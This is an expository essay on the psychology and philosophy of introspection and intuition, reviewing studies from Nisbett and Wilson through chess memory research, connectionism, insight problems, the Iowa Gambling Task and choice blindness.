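Nisbett had an answer to this in a 1980 book with Lee Ross, which MacCoun (1983) quotes in *In Search of Introspection*. A student may know a warm Belgian psychology instructor or a cold one, but never two who differ only in warmth, because "life itself has a between design". This describes everyday life fairly and explains why people so often get causes wrong. But errors that come from lacking a comparison are little evidence about whether people can observe what went on in their minds.

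Ericsson and Simon's defence also has a weakness. The studies they criticize didn't record what people were attending to, so Ericsson and Simon admit they can only speculate about what those people could have reported. If every false report counts as a sign that the person wasn't attending to the real cause, nothing could prove the theory wrong. Testing it requires independent evidence of what people attended to, which thinking aloud can sometimes provide.

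Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, accuse Nisbett and Wilson of the same fault. If a false report shows that people lack access, and a true one is only a good guess, no report could count against the claim. The comparison with observers partly answers this objection, since it would be evidence against Nisbett and Wilson if people consistently reported more accurately than well-informed observers. But Smith and Miller also object that Nisbett and Bellows, in their study of the job applicant, made that comparison by averaging over all the readers.

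Suppose half the readers like the applicant more because she spilled her coffee, and the other half like her less by the same amount. The average effect is zero. Observers who guess that spilled coffee makes no difference will match the average, even though they are wrong about every reader. If the readers all report their own reactions correctly, their reports will also average zero. Comparing averages therefore can't show that the readers know far more about their reactions than the observers do.

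Smith and Miller reanalysed the data person by person and found what they considered clear evidence of access. According to MacCoun, readers who said that something had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings, and the correlations were small but statistically significant. This finding and the original result can both be right, because readers as a group may have been wrong about which factors mattered most, while individual readers knew whether a factor had affected them more than it affected other people. However, the finding is weak evidence of introspection, because nobody knows how a particular reader would have rated the applicant without the spilled coffee, and a reader who had given a high rating could have inferred that the applicant's good points must have impressed her.

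*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, revisits the stocking study and argues that introspection is supposed to reveal the decision process itself, not the causes of that process, as researchers had assumed. It says they also confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back on a decision after making it. On this view, a shopper who doesn't know that the position of the stockings affected her may still know what it was like to compare them and settle on a pair.

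The distinction is useful because people can fail to detect an outside influence and still report their own thoughts accurately. But defending introspection this way means accepting that it is less informative. If the last pair's position made it look better, a shopper who was aware only of comparing and choosing missed the part of the process that decided the outcome, which is usually what we want to know when we ask people why they chose something.

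### Comparing reports with each person's own choices

Researchers can avoid the problem with averages by having each person make many judgments, which lets them identify what influences that person. The early results, which MacCoun reviews, were mixed. Wright and Rip (1981) had 140 high school students and their parents rank 32 imaginary colleges, and found that people described their own preferences more accurately than their relatives did. But Weiss and Brown had women record their mood and its possible causes every day for two months, and found large differences between what seemed to affect the women's moods and what the women thought affected them. Observers gave almost the same answers as the women.

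MacCoun ran an experiment with 146 students, who either rated how much they would like 32 imaginary people or, as observers, studied someone else's ratings. Their reports of what had influenced the ratings were more accurate than chance. But thinking aloud did not make raters significantly more accurate, and neither did reporting immediately instead of a week later. Raters also did not significantly outperform observers. With only about 16 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

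Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had far more data, from 723 people who made choices and 421 observers across five studies. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options, either imaginary homes to rent or real films, each described by nine attributes. Choosers knew to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be asked about it. In the film study, they had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, so their choices had a small consequence.

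The researchers then fitted computational models to each person's choices. In the standard model, a person gives each attribute i a weight wᵢ between −1 and 1, and an option has a score xᵢ on that attribute. The option's value V is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉. The probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))), where β is higher for people who more consistently choose the option they value more.

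People also take shortcuts. They may base a decision on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, so there are six possible methods, including the standard one with no shortcuts.

The method a person uses can change their choice even when the weights stay the same. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.6 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. The standard method gives A a value of 0.47 and B a value of 0.555, so B is better. Someone who looks only at size will choose A. Someone who keeps both weights but notices only which home is better on each attribute will also choose A, because A then gets 0.75 for size and B gets 0.20 for its kitchen. Over 100 choices, researchers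 can learn a lot from differences like these about how a person is choosing. When Morris and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated choosers, it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them.

Only 40% of the real choosers used the standard method, which earlier studies had assumed everyone used. After the last choice, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute and how well a description of each shortcut matched what they had done. The table compares their reports with the fitted models.

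| Choices | People | Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | The same, without people who used one attribute | People who reported the best-fitting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they could get a near-perfect correlation just by naming it. The others were almost as accurate, as the table shows. The researchers had also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which three of them gave.

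People knew much less about their method than about their weights. Most of them got the method wrong, though they did better than the roughly 17% accuracy expected from guessing. The decision scientists had expected this, predicting 36% accuracy on average. Accuracy about the method is not strictly comparable with accuracy about the weights, because people had to be right about all three shortcuts to count as correct, while a correlation can be high when answers are only nearly right. But people also did poorly on a more lenient measure. Their average error about each shortcut was between 0.28 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 or 0.43 by chance.

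Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Questionnaires about how well people thought they knew themselves did not predict who would be accurate.

### Choosers against observers

Morris and colleagues also ran a test like the one Nisbett and Wilson had suggested for stockbrokers. Each observer went through all 100 of one chooser's choices, clicked on the options that person had picked, and then answered the same questions as the chooser about how that person had chosen. Observers, but not choosers, earned a bonus for accurate answers. Other researchers now make similar comparisons with AI models.

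The choosers still did better. Their average correlation for weights was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to name the right method, although their lead in the film study was not statistically significant on another measure of method accuracy. The observers' scores show that people can learn a lot about a choice from outside, but the choosers evidently had some further information.

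Nisbett and Wilson could reply that they always expected accurate reports when the real influences are noticeable and plausible. The size of a home is both, especially when it appears in a labelled table. That reply would explain why choosers were accurate, but not why they were more accurate than observers who saw the same tables and choices.

Their better reply is that choosers knew their own tastes and could report them without observing how they made any of the 100 choices. The weight a person gives to kitchens is very close to an evaluation, which Nisbett and Wilson count among the contents of the mind. Morris and colleagues doubt that such private knowledge explains the whole difference between choosers and observers. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser. But a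 person can know that she cares about kitchens without having rented many homes, and two people of the same age and background can want different things. The method of choosing is closer to what Nisbett and Wilson meant by a process, and most choosers reported it incorrectly.

Morris and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out such explanations, and suggest an experiment that might. Researchers could use a subtle visual cue to change how people choose, in a way nobody would predict, then see whether people can report the change. Knowing their own tastes wouldn't help them. The stocking study was a crude version of this test, and people in it didn't report the influence on their choices.

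### From trade-offs to gut feelings

The people choosing homes saw every attribute written out in words and had at least seven seconds before they could answer. If Ericsson and Simon are right, these are close to ideal conditions for reporting afterwards how they chose. A nurse looking at a newborn has no table of attributes, and with enough practice she may no longer attend to the separate signs. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of an influence when it is less explicit. They also worry that making 100 low-stakes choices may have pushed people towards simple strategies that are easy to notice, although people who used several attributes were fairly accurate too.

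An unpublished 1975 study by Baranowski, which Ericsson and Simon describe, comes closer to expert intuition. Psychologists made two series of clinical judgments. Some had to talk through the second series, and the experimenter asked them for more explanation whenever a case seemed to need it. Those who talked took two or three times as long as those who worked in silence, and their judgments were less consistent with their own first series. Ericsson and Simon think that explaining a practised judgment makes people switch from recognizing a pattern to reasoning about it. If so, the psychologists may have accurately described how they made the second series of judgments, but not the first.

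## The view that intuition has no reasoning steps to report

Perhaps the nurse can't say how she recognized sepsis because she didn't reason at all. People mean different things by this kind of claim. Some think expert judgment is recognition, like knowing a face. Others think skilled people don't use rules or sentences even unconsciously. Some philosophers describe intuition, whatever its cause, as a way of seeing that something is true.

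### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), imagines an expert cook in Singapore whose friend asks how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers promptly, then says that she has no systematic rules and just uses her intuition, which comes from experience. Simon, who developed the theory of verbal reports with Ericsson, thinks she has described expertise correctly. In his account, a cue in the situation gives her access to a memory that contains the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he writes. When we recognize a friend, we know that we recognize them, but not which features we used.

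Simon models recognition with *productions*, which are instructions of the form "if this condition holds, do that". In a simplified model of a doctor, some symptoms trigger a diagnosis, and the diagnosis makes the doctor recall what they know about treatment. The doctor can report the diagnosis, which is a step between the symptoms and the treatment. But the doctor gets from the symptoms to the diagnosis only by matching a pattern, and can't observe that matching.

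The best-known evidence comes from chess. Adriaan de Groot had found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, but better ones, and that they can rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner in *Perception in Chess* (1973). The master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt at positions from the middle of real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces. The amateur placed about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged randomly, skill made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

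That last result may be overstated. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* reports that experts remember random material from their own field better than non-experts do. A modest advantage wouldn't seriously challenge the theory, because a random board can contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance.

Chase and Simon also timed the gaps between the pieces players put down. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other often defended each other, stood side by side or were of the same type. Pieces separated by a longer gap were related about as often as expected by chance, with a few exceptions. They took each quick run of pieces to be a *chunk*, a familiar group that a person remembers as one item. In the middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Over three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to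 three familiar types, such as chains of pawns.

The theory also predicted that all the players would recall about the same number of chunks, since a master's short-term memory is no larger than anyone else's. But the master recalled 7.7 on average and the beginner 5.3. The master may have grouped chunks into larger structures, or correctly guessed some positions from where pieces usually stand.

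In a further test with nine new positions, the master recognized the games that four of them came from, always within a second. Recognizing the game hardly helped, since he placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those positions and 79% in the others. He was evidently recognizing parts of the board, so even fast recognition seems to have intermediate steps.

The study had only three players, and it measured memory for positions, not the choice of moves. Simon infers that the same patterns also bring good moves to mind. He points out that a master who plays many weaker opponents at once, with almost no time to look ahead, plays only a little worse than in a tournament. He sees no conflict between intuition and analysis, and a master in a tournament uses both. How much to trust such recognition depends on the experience behind it.

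### How practice can remove a step

According to Chase and Simon, years of practice turn slow, conscious reasoning into fast, unconscious perception. Mental arithmetic shows two ways this could happen. A child adding 4 and 3 may start at 4 and count "5, 6, 7", and can report the 5 and the 6 as intermediate steps. An adult just thinks "7". The adult may still be counting, too fast to notice the steps, or may have memorized the answer and no longer go through 5 and 6 at all.

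An adult who is asked why 4 + 3 is 7 can justify the answer by counting up from 4. They may have worked out the sum that way as a child. But if they now retrieve the answer from memory, counting is not what caused them to give it this time.

Fast counting and retrieving a memorized answer feel the same, so introspection won't distinguish them, but timing might. If an adult counts, the time to add n should be roughly a + bn, where b is the time for each count and a covers everything else, so the time should rise by the same amount whenever n increases by 1. Retrieval gives no reason to expect such regular increases, although larger sums might still take longer because people practice them less. Mistakes could also help. Someone who miscounts 3 + 4 will probably say 6 or 8, while someone who retrieves the wrong fact might say 12, which is 3 × 4. Another test is to give people sums they have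 never met, which a fast counting procedure should be able to solve without a memorized answer.

Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human experts), thought that practice hides the steps. In his example, we have to think hard about the steps when we learn to tie our shoes, but later the knowledge is "compiled" and no longer needs attention. Ericsson and Simon used the same comparison.

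### Experts who don't follow rules

In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argue that with practice people stop using rules, rather than continuing to follow them unconsciously. They describe five stages of learning a skill such as driving. A novice shifts into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour, and an advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver who takes an exit ramp too fast considers the speed and the road surface, then decides what to do. A proficient driver feels that the car is going too fast but still has to decide whether to brake, while an expert slows down without having to decide.

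The Dreyfuses argue that the expert "is simply not following any rules" and, when pressed for them, goes back to the ones taught to beginners. When Feigenbaum suggested rules to experts, they would agree with a rule, then add that anyone who had seen enough cases would know it wasn't true. He complained that knowledge was at risk of becoming "ten thousand special cases", and the Dreyfuses reply that expertise does consist of those special cases.

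But experts' failure to state good rules fits both theories. Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program using rules he had collected from masters, and it never became a champion. He concluded that the masters didn't know enough about their own mental processes. The Dreyfuses point out that computers following experts' rules had not matched the experts. Programs have since beaten the best human players at chess and Go, but largely through search and learning rather than rules dictated by experts, so their success is weak evidence about whether human experts use rules.

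Stuart Dreyfus also ran an experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own. This is good evidence, though from only one player, that strong chess doesn't need much conscious analysis. It doesn't rule out unconscious analysis.

The Dreyfuses' view is closer to Simon's than it sounds. They mention an estimate that a master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position, and they think an expert has learned which response suits each type. A list of 50,000 productions, each pairing one type of position with a response, would do the same thing. You could call these productions rules, but a rule like "in this position, attack" doesn't include the reason attacking is a good idea. The remaining disagreement is about whether the expert identifies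 the type of position by checking separate features.

### Networks whose states are not reasons

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposes a mechanism that could produce skill without such rules. He distinguishes the *conscious rule interpreter*, which follows instructions one at a time, from the *intuitive processor*, which handles perception, fluent speech and practically every other skill. Cognitive scientists had traditionally assumed that the intuitive processor also follows rules, using roughly the same concepts as conscious thought. Smolensky rejects this and hypothesizes that the intuitive processor is a neural network whose knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between its units.

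In such a network, a concept is a pattern of values across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Suppose a network with three units represents "weak king" as (1, 1, 0) and "strong pawns" as (0, 1, 1). A chess position with both features might produce the sum of the two patterns, (1, 2, 1), where the 2 comes from both the king and the pawns. Smolensky's example is a model that turns English verbs into the past tense. It represents "go" as a large pattern over features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which few English speakers have thought about.

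This network has plenty of intermediate steps, because changing the value of a unit can change the output. But the value of a single unit isn't a reason. Smolensky claims that only a description of the units can be complete and exact, and that any description in terms of concepts will be partial, informal or approximate. So even an observer who could see everything in the network wouldn't find a complete chain of reasoning. The pattern for "weak king" may still affect the choice of move, though, and an approximate description that includes it may explain most of what the network does.

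Smolensky presents this view as a set of hypotheses, and in 1988 he thought it far from clear whether networks could perform high-level cognitive tasks. Language models have since removed that doubt, but a network can perform the same tasks as people in a different way. He also answers the objection that a network can run on an ordinary computer, which does follow rules. Those rules are about connection strengths and unit values, not kings and pawns, so the network still doesn't reason about chess by following them.

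### Seeing that something is true

Philosophers who compare intuition with seeing are mostly interested in what it is like to have one. Chudnoff, in *The Rational Roles of Intuition*, agrees with George Bealer and others that an intuition is its own kind of experience, not a belief or an inclination to believe. He contrasts two claims:

- If a < 1, then 2 − 2a > 0.
- √7 + √10 > √3 + √17.

After a moment's thought, most people can see that the first claim is true, because they can see how 2 − 2a depends on a. Chudnoff says that most of us can know the second only by calculating or by taking someone's word for it. The second claim is false as printed, since the left side is about 5.81 and the right side about 5.86. The mistake is easy to miss, which lends some support to his point.

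In *The Intellectual Given*, Bengson (2015) calls intuitions *presentations* because, like visual experiences, they present something as being so. You can memorize that the square root of 2209 is 47 and believe it without its ever striking you as true. In his example of an intuition, Ramanujan notices a cab numbered 1729 and immediately sees that this is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³).

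Bengson calls such states "baseless", meaning only that the person doesn't consciously form them on the basis of other mental states. He allows that unconscious computations may precede and help cause them, so his view is compatible with hidden steps. The cab example shows how hard it is to identify a presentation from outside. If Ramanujan had worked out the fact about the cab's number years earlier, Simon could explain the response as recognition. Bengson's question is whether the fact struck Ramanujan as true at that moment, and only Ramanujan could have answered that.

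Chudnoff, in *In Search of Intuition*, goes further and allows intuitions that result from conscious reasoning. A curve can pass through every point of a square, though most people think at first that it can't, because a line has no width. In David Hilbert's construction, you divide a square with sides of length 1 into four smaller squares and draw a path through all of them. Then you divide each smaller square into four, draw a longer path through all of those, and keep repeating this. After n rounds there are 4ⁿ small squares, each with sides of length 1/2ⁿ. The path passes through every one, so no point is farther from it than the diagonal of a small square, √2/2ⁿ. This distance shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the curve that the paths approach passes through every point.

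Someone who has followed the argument can report its steps. Chudnoff thinks they may also come to see for themselves that the curve fills the square, just as someone may use a treasure map to find a chest and then see the gold inside. He uses "intuition" for more than judgments that arrive without awareness of any reasoning. On his view, we can't tell from the fact that someone has an intuition whether there were steps or whether the person can report them.

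His view also provides a possible counterexample to the recognition theory. An expert in physics sees at once that one problem about a sloping surface calls for Newton's laws and another for the conservation of energy, while a novice thinks they look alike. If the expert explains the difference, the novice may see it too, without having stored hundreds of similar problems. Simon could reply that the novice has understood an explanation rather than had an intuition, so the disagreement is partly about what "intuition" means.

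### Operations that awareness can't divide

In the forum post *Intuition*, Rafael Harth claims that people use the word for results they can't explain afterward. He concludes that there is only one mode of thinking and that its steps are nearly always hidden. If someone asks you for 8 times 5, "forty" appears, and if someone asks you to picture a hammer, a picture appears. You don't observe how your brain produced either. Harth calls these operations *primitives*. They are indivisible only from the point of view of awareness, and Harth does not claim that each one corresponds to a physical thing in the brain.

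People have different primitives, the mental steps they can't break into smaller ones. A programmer may know at once that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while someone else has to keep doubling to get there, and may double 512 by doubling 500 and 12 separately. That person can report more steps than the programmer, but can't say how they doubled 500. On this account, Ramanujan had an unusually powerful primitive that took him straight from a problem to a solution. If so, there may be a limit to how far anyone can break an expert's judgment into parts that others can check.

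A commenter on the post suggests that we should be surprised that people can observe any of their own thinking, rather than that they can't observe all of it. A calculator gives correct answers without explaining them, and building one that explained them would take a lot of extra work.

Harth's example of a conjecture that feels true before anyone has a proof shows that the word "intuition" is a poor guide to causes, but not that the feeling and the proof came from the same kind of thinking. The person can check the proof line by line and will give it up if one line is wrong, though the feeling that the conjecture is true may survive. Kaplan's chess also suggests a difference, since adding numbers should have interfered more with his play if both depended on the same process. Harth could reasonably reply that conscious reasoning is a long chain of primitives and intuition a short one, but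 that would bring back much of the distinction the post was meant to remove.

### Missing steps and hidden steps

All of these accounts include intermediate steps, if an intermediate step is any state on which the conclusion causally depends. For Chase and Simon the steps are chunks, for Smolensky they are the values of units, and for Harth they are whatever happens inside a primitive. Even Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that the expert's brain learns to tell situations apart, so some state of the brain has to register the difference. But intuition may lack a step that is also a *reason*, meaning a state whose content supports the conclusion, as "the king is exposed" supports an attack. When a person reports no reason, we can't tell from that alone whether such a step is missing or merely hidden.

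A chess experiment could help test whether intuition involves unconscious reasoning steps. Suppose a familiar attack works only when a certain square is empty. An experimenter could put a pawn on that square, leave everything else alone, and give players too little time to analyze the position. Players whose brains work through the attack unconsciously should reject it, while players who respond to the overall pattern should still want to attack.

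If the players reject the attack, though, they may have learned a second pattern that includes the pawn. The experimenter would therefore need positions that were new to the players in the relevant respect, and it is hard to know what a master has seen in decades of play. With an artificial network, researchers can control the training examples and also change its internal state. They could look for the internal pattern that represents "weak king", remove it while leaving the board as it is, and see whether the network stops attacking. If it does, and its other abilities are unaffected, then the network has a step that works like a reason, even if its output never mentions one. Failing to find such a pattern would be weaker evidence that the network has no such step, because the researchers may have been looking for the wrong concept.

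## Experiments on unseen progress and invented explanations

Psychologists have to look for hidden steps indirectly, because nobody can remove the pattern for "weak king" from a chess master's brain. They can interrupt people before they find an answer and test whether they already know something useful about it. They can also let people make a choice, secretly swap what they chose for what they rejected, and see whether they give reasons for choosing the option they rejected.

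### Guessing that an answer exists

In a 1990 experiment, Kenneth Bowers and colleagues showed people two sets of three words at a time. Only one set had a common associate, a word that goes with all three. For example, goat, pass and green all go with *mountain*, but spoon, lion and ticket have no such word in common (*Personality, Stress, and Intuition*). People who couldn't find the associate had to guess which set had one, and they guessed right more often than expected by chance. The usual interpretation is the title of a Macmillan textbook figure about these word sets, *Insightful Solutions Are Really Incremental*.

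Bowers and colleagues thought that each clue activates related ideas in memory, and that an idea becomes conscious once its activation passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and each of the three words adds 0.3 to the activation of *mountain*. The total of 0.9 is too low for the person to think of *mountain*, but higher than the activation of anything related to spoon, lion and ticket. The person can sense that the first three words are related without knowing why. In another of their experiments, people saw clues to a single word one at a time and guessed after each. Their guesses tended to get closer in meaning to the answer before they found it, as the theory predicts.

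The ability is real but small. Zander, Horr and colleagues (2015), in *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process*, gave a version of the task to German students in a brain scanner and analysed the results of 19 of them. When the students didn't know the associate, they judged 63.6% of the connected sets to be connected, but also 48.8% of the unconnected ones. Someone with those rates who saw equal numbers of each would be right about 57% of the time. The gap between the two rates falls from 14.8 percentage points to 7.5 if we count only the "connected" answers where students immediately said they couldn't name the link.

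A result like this has other possible explanations. The students pressed a button to say whether they knew the associate, and when they said yes, they could write down the right word afterwards only 63% of the time. Their reports of not knowing it may have been unreliable too. People may also notice that two of the words are related, as *goat* and *green* are through grass, and use that to guess without having made any progress towards *mountain*.

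Zander and colleagues also found that brain activity differed in amount rather than in kind between students who only sensed a link and students who could name it. They take this as evidence that intuition builds up gradually, but it is weak evidence because the same brain areas could be active whether an answer arrives gradually or all at once.

Experiments that supply the hidden information are more convincing, because the experimenter decides who gets it. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) describe three experiments by Hattori, Sloman and Orita in which people solved more puzzles, in some cases five times as many, after seeing hints they weren't aware of. An effect that large calls for some caution, but the result agrees with Maier's experiment with the swaying cord, which Landrum replicated in 1990.

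Together these results favour the view that there are steps people can't report, but they don't show that those steps are reasoning. Activation that spreads from *goat* to *mountain* is closer to what Simon called recognition, and a network like Smolensky's could produce it without containing any reasons.

### Feeling close to an answer

If an answer builds up gradually, people might be able to feel it coming. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked people to mark how close they felt to a solution every 15 seconds, on a line from cold to hot. Half of the problems were of a kind that people are supposed to solve suddenly. One asked when water lilies cover half of a lake if their area doubles every day and they cover the whole lake after 60 days. The answer is day 59, which is obvious once you think backwards from the end. The other problems,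 such as the Tower of Hanoi, took a series of moves.

In the first experiment, 19 people gave usable ratings, which rose more steadily for the problems that took several moves. The second experiment replaced those problems with school algebra, and 39 students gave usable ratings. Metcalfe and Wiebe paired every algebra problem a student had solved with every insight problem that student had solved. The student's score is (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs in which ratings rose faster for the algebra problem and D is the number in which they rose faster for the insight problem. A score of 1 means that ratings always rose faster for algebra, and 0 means that there was no difference. The average score was 0.35, which corresponds to ratings rising faster for the algebra problem in about two thirds of the pairs and for the insight problem in about one third.

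Before they started, each student also ranked five insight problems and five algebra problems by how likely they were to solve them, and estimated their chances. The results below come from 48 students. The last two rows use the same kind of score as before, so 1 means a ranking perfectly predicted which problems a student would solve, and 0 means it did not help predict this.

| | Insight problems | Algebra problems |
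|---|---|---|
| Share that students expected to solve | 59% | 73% |
| Share that they solved | 34% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the student's own ranking | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy of a ranking by how many students solved each problem | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Anyone who knew how hard the problems were for students in general could predict much better than a particular student which ones that student would solve. Metcalfe and Wiebe conclude that the idea of privileged access was "overwhelmingly wrong in this experiment". But they asked students for forecasts, and a student who can't predict which problem she will solve may still be able to say how she solved it.

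The flat ratings may not contradict Bowers, because people were rating how close they felt, which may differ from how close they were. In the example above, *mountain* could be at 0.9 while the person still feels cold. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks cite both lines of research as evidence of processes that people can't report. Alternatively, people may make no progress until they suddenly see the problem differently. An experimenter could test between these explanations by interrupting people who feel cold and having them choose between the right answer and a plausible wrong one. If they choose correctly more often than chance, they have made progress without feeling it. Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016) note in *Intuition and Insight* that researchers have mostly studied gradual intuition and sudden insight separately, with different tasks, and suggest using word triads to study both.

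Metcalfe and Wiebe also lacked a clear test for which problems required insight. They relied largely on what other authors had called insight problems, left out some that earlier participants had said they could solve through steady work, and admit that their criterion was "not well defined". They then propose to define insight by the flat ratings, which would make their main finding true by definition. In a later experiment, *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), 51 people tried to work out how magic tricks were done. It found no difference in warmth between solutions that came with insight and solutions that didn't, so the flat pattern may depend on which problems are used.

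The algebra results fit Ericsson and Simon's theory well. Someone solving an equation has each line in short-term memory and can see how much is left to do. The ratings on the insight problems are compatible with either hidden steps or no steps.

### Bad decks and sweaty hands

The neurologist Antonio Damasio has proposed that bodily reactions help people make decisions. In his theory, a person who considers an option that has gone badly before has a faint bodily reaction, which he calls a *somatic marker*. This reaction can steer the person away from the option, sometimes before they are aware of anything wrong with it.

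Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this with a card game in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). Players choose cards from four decks. Every card wins play money, $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a loss. Ten cards from a $100 deck win $1,000 and lose $1,250, while ten from a $50 deck win $500 and lose $250, so the $100 decks lose money in the long run. Players don't know this, or that the game will end after 100 cards.

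Ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, played the game while electrodes measured how much their skin was sweating. After the first 20 cards, and after every ten from then on, the experimenters asked them what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. By about card 50, the healthy players had a hunch that the $100 decks were riskier. By about card 80, seven of the ten could explain why. But according to the researchers, the healthy players had begun to avoid those decks, and to sweat more just before choosing from them, while they still said they knew nothing. The patients never developed this sweating response, and they kept choosing badly, even the ones who worked out which decks were bad.

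If this is right, the healthy players had a hidden step that an instrument could detect. That step would not include a reason, because sweating doesn't indicate what is wrong with a deck.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than they had said. An open question like "tell me all you know" doesn't help people remember, and they may keep quiet about anything they aren't sure of. Maia and McClelland also point out that the healthy players' preference for the good decks during the period of supposed ignorance was not statistically significant.

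The researchers had 20 students play the game with the original questions and another 20 play it with a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck and estimated what it would pay on average. The questionnaire also asked how much each deck won per card, how often it lost and how much it lost, and which deck they would choose if they had to stick with one. From these answers the researchers could calculate what each player ought to expect. If a player thinks a deck wins w dollars on every card and loses an average of l dollars on k cards out of ten, the expected result per card is w − (k/10) × l. One of the bad decks wins $100 on every card and loses $1,250 on about one card in ten, so its expected result is 100 − (1/10) × 1,250, a loss of $25 per card. A player who can give those three figures knows enough to avoid the deck, even without doing the calculation.

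Maia and McClelland also changed what counts as a good choice. The cards come in a fixed order, and one of the bad decks pays $100 nine times before its first loss. A player who has seen only those nine cards has good reason to prefer that deck. They therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that player best so far.

When first asked, after 20 cards, most players could name one of their two best decks. They named a good deck more reliably than they chose one, and nearly everyone who was choosing well could give figures that supported the choice. Most of the few exceptions look like luck. One of these players seems to have given up and chosen at random after losing $1,250 for the second time. One woman chose well while giving figures that favored the wrong deck, but she had explained in words what was good and bad about the decks.

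The students who got the original questions seemed to know about as little as Bechara's players had. In the analysis closest to the original one, 60% of them never fully explained the game. Yet this group took an average of 58.6 cards from the $50 decks, against 63.6 in the group with the questionnaire, a difference that was not statistically significant. So players probably knew a good deal that their answers to the open questions didn't show.

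The detailed questions may also have taught the players something. Players in that group were more likely to choose a good deck on the card right after the questions, although this effect disappeared within the next few cards. With only 20 people in each group, the study could not rule out an effect of as many as 14 extra good cards from the questionnaire.

The result favours the view that people can report some of their steps, but Maia and McClelland caution that it doesn't show what caused the players' choices. Players could report knowledge that would justify their choices, but they may have worked out their figures only when asked. The same memories might supply both their answers and their choice of card, with no conscious thought connecting the two. Maia and McClelland suggest giving players a second task that occupies working memory, much as Julio Kaplan added numbers while he played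 chess. If the players still chose well, they probably weren't relying on conscious reasoning.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, accept that the new study undermines the traditional test for unconscious knowledge, which is to ask people what they know. But they say their theory was always about emotion and doesn't depend on whether the players were conscious of the facts. They ask why, if sweating merely reflects what people know, the patients who knew which decks were bad didn't sweat before choosing from them.

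Maia and McClelland (2005) replied that by card 50 at least 80% of their players knew that the $50 decks were better, and that the original study had no statistically significant evidence of a difference in sweating before then. The players may therefore have sweated because they already knew which decks were better, or they may have been reacting to the size of the possible losses. When Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses, people sweated more before choosing from the good decks, and chose them anyway. Fellows and Farah found that the patients did about as well as healthy people when the cards were reordered so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. The patients' difficulty may be in giving up an early favourite. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) reviewed the wider evidence in *The somatic marker hypothesis* and concluded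 that the theory needed more support.

The game gives no good reason to believe that the healthy players had hidden guidance, though nobody has shown that they lacked it. Some of the patients could correctly say that a deck was bad and then take another card from it. The knowledge they reported wasn't controlling their choices, so even a true and relevant statement about a choice can fail to explain it.

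### Explaining a choice that nobody made

In most studies of explanation, nobody knows the real reason for a person's choice. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to explain some choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

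People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% when counting those they said afterwards they had suspected. When they missed a switch, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and some mentioned details that the face they had chosen didn't have, such as earrings. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. They later found it in a supermarket too, where they had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas and then secretly switched the containers. The shoppers detected no more than a third of those switches.

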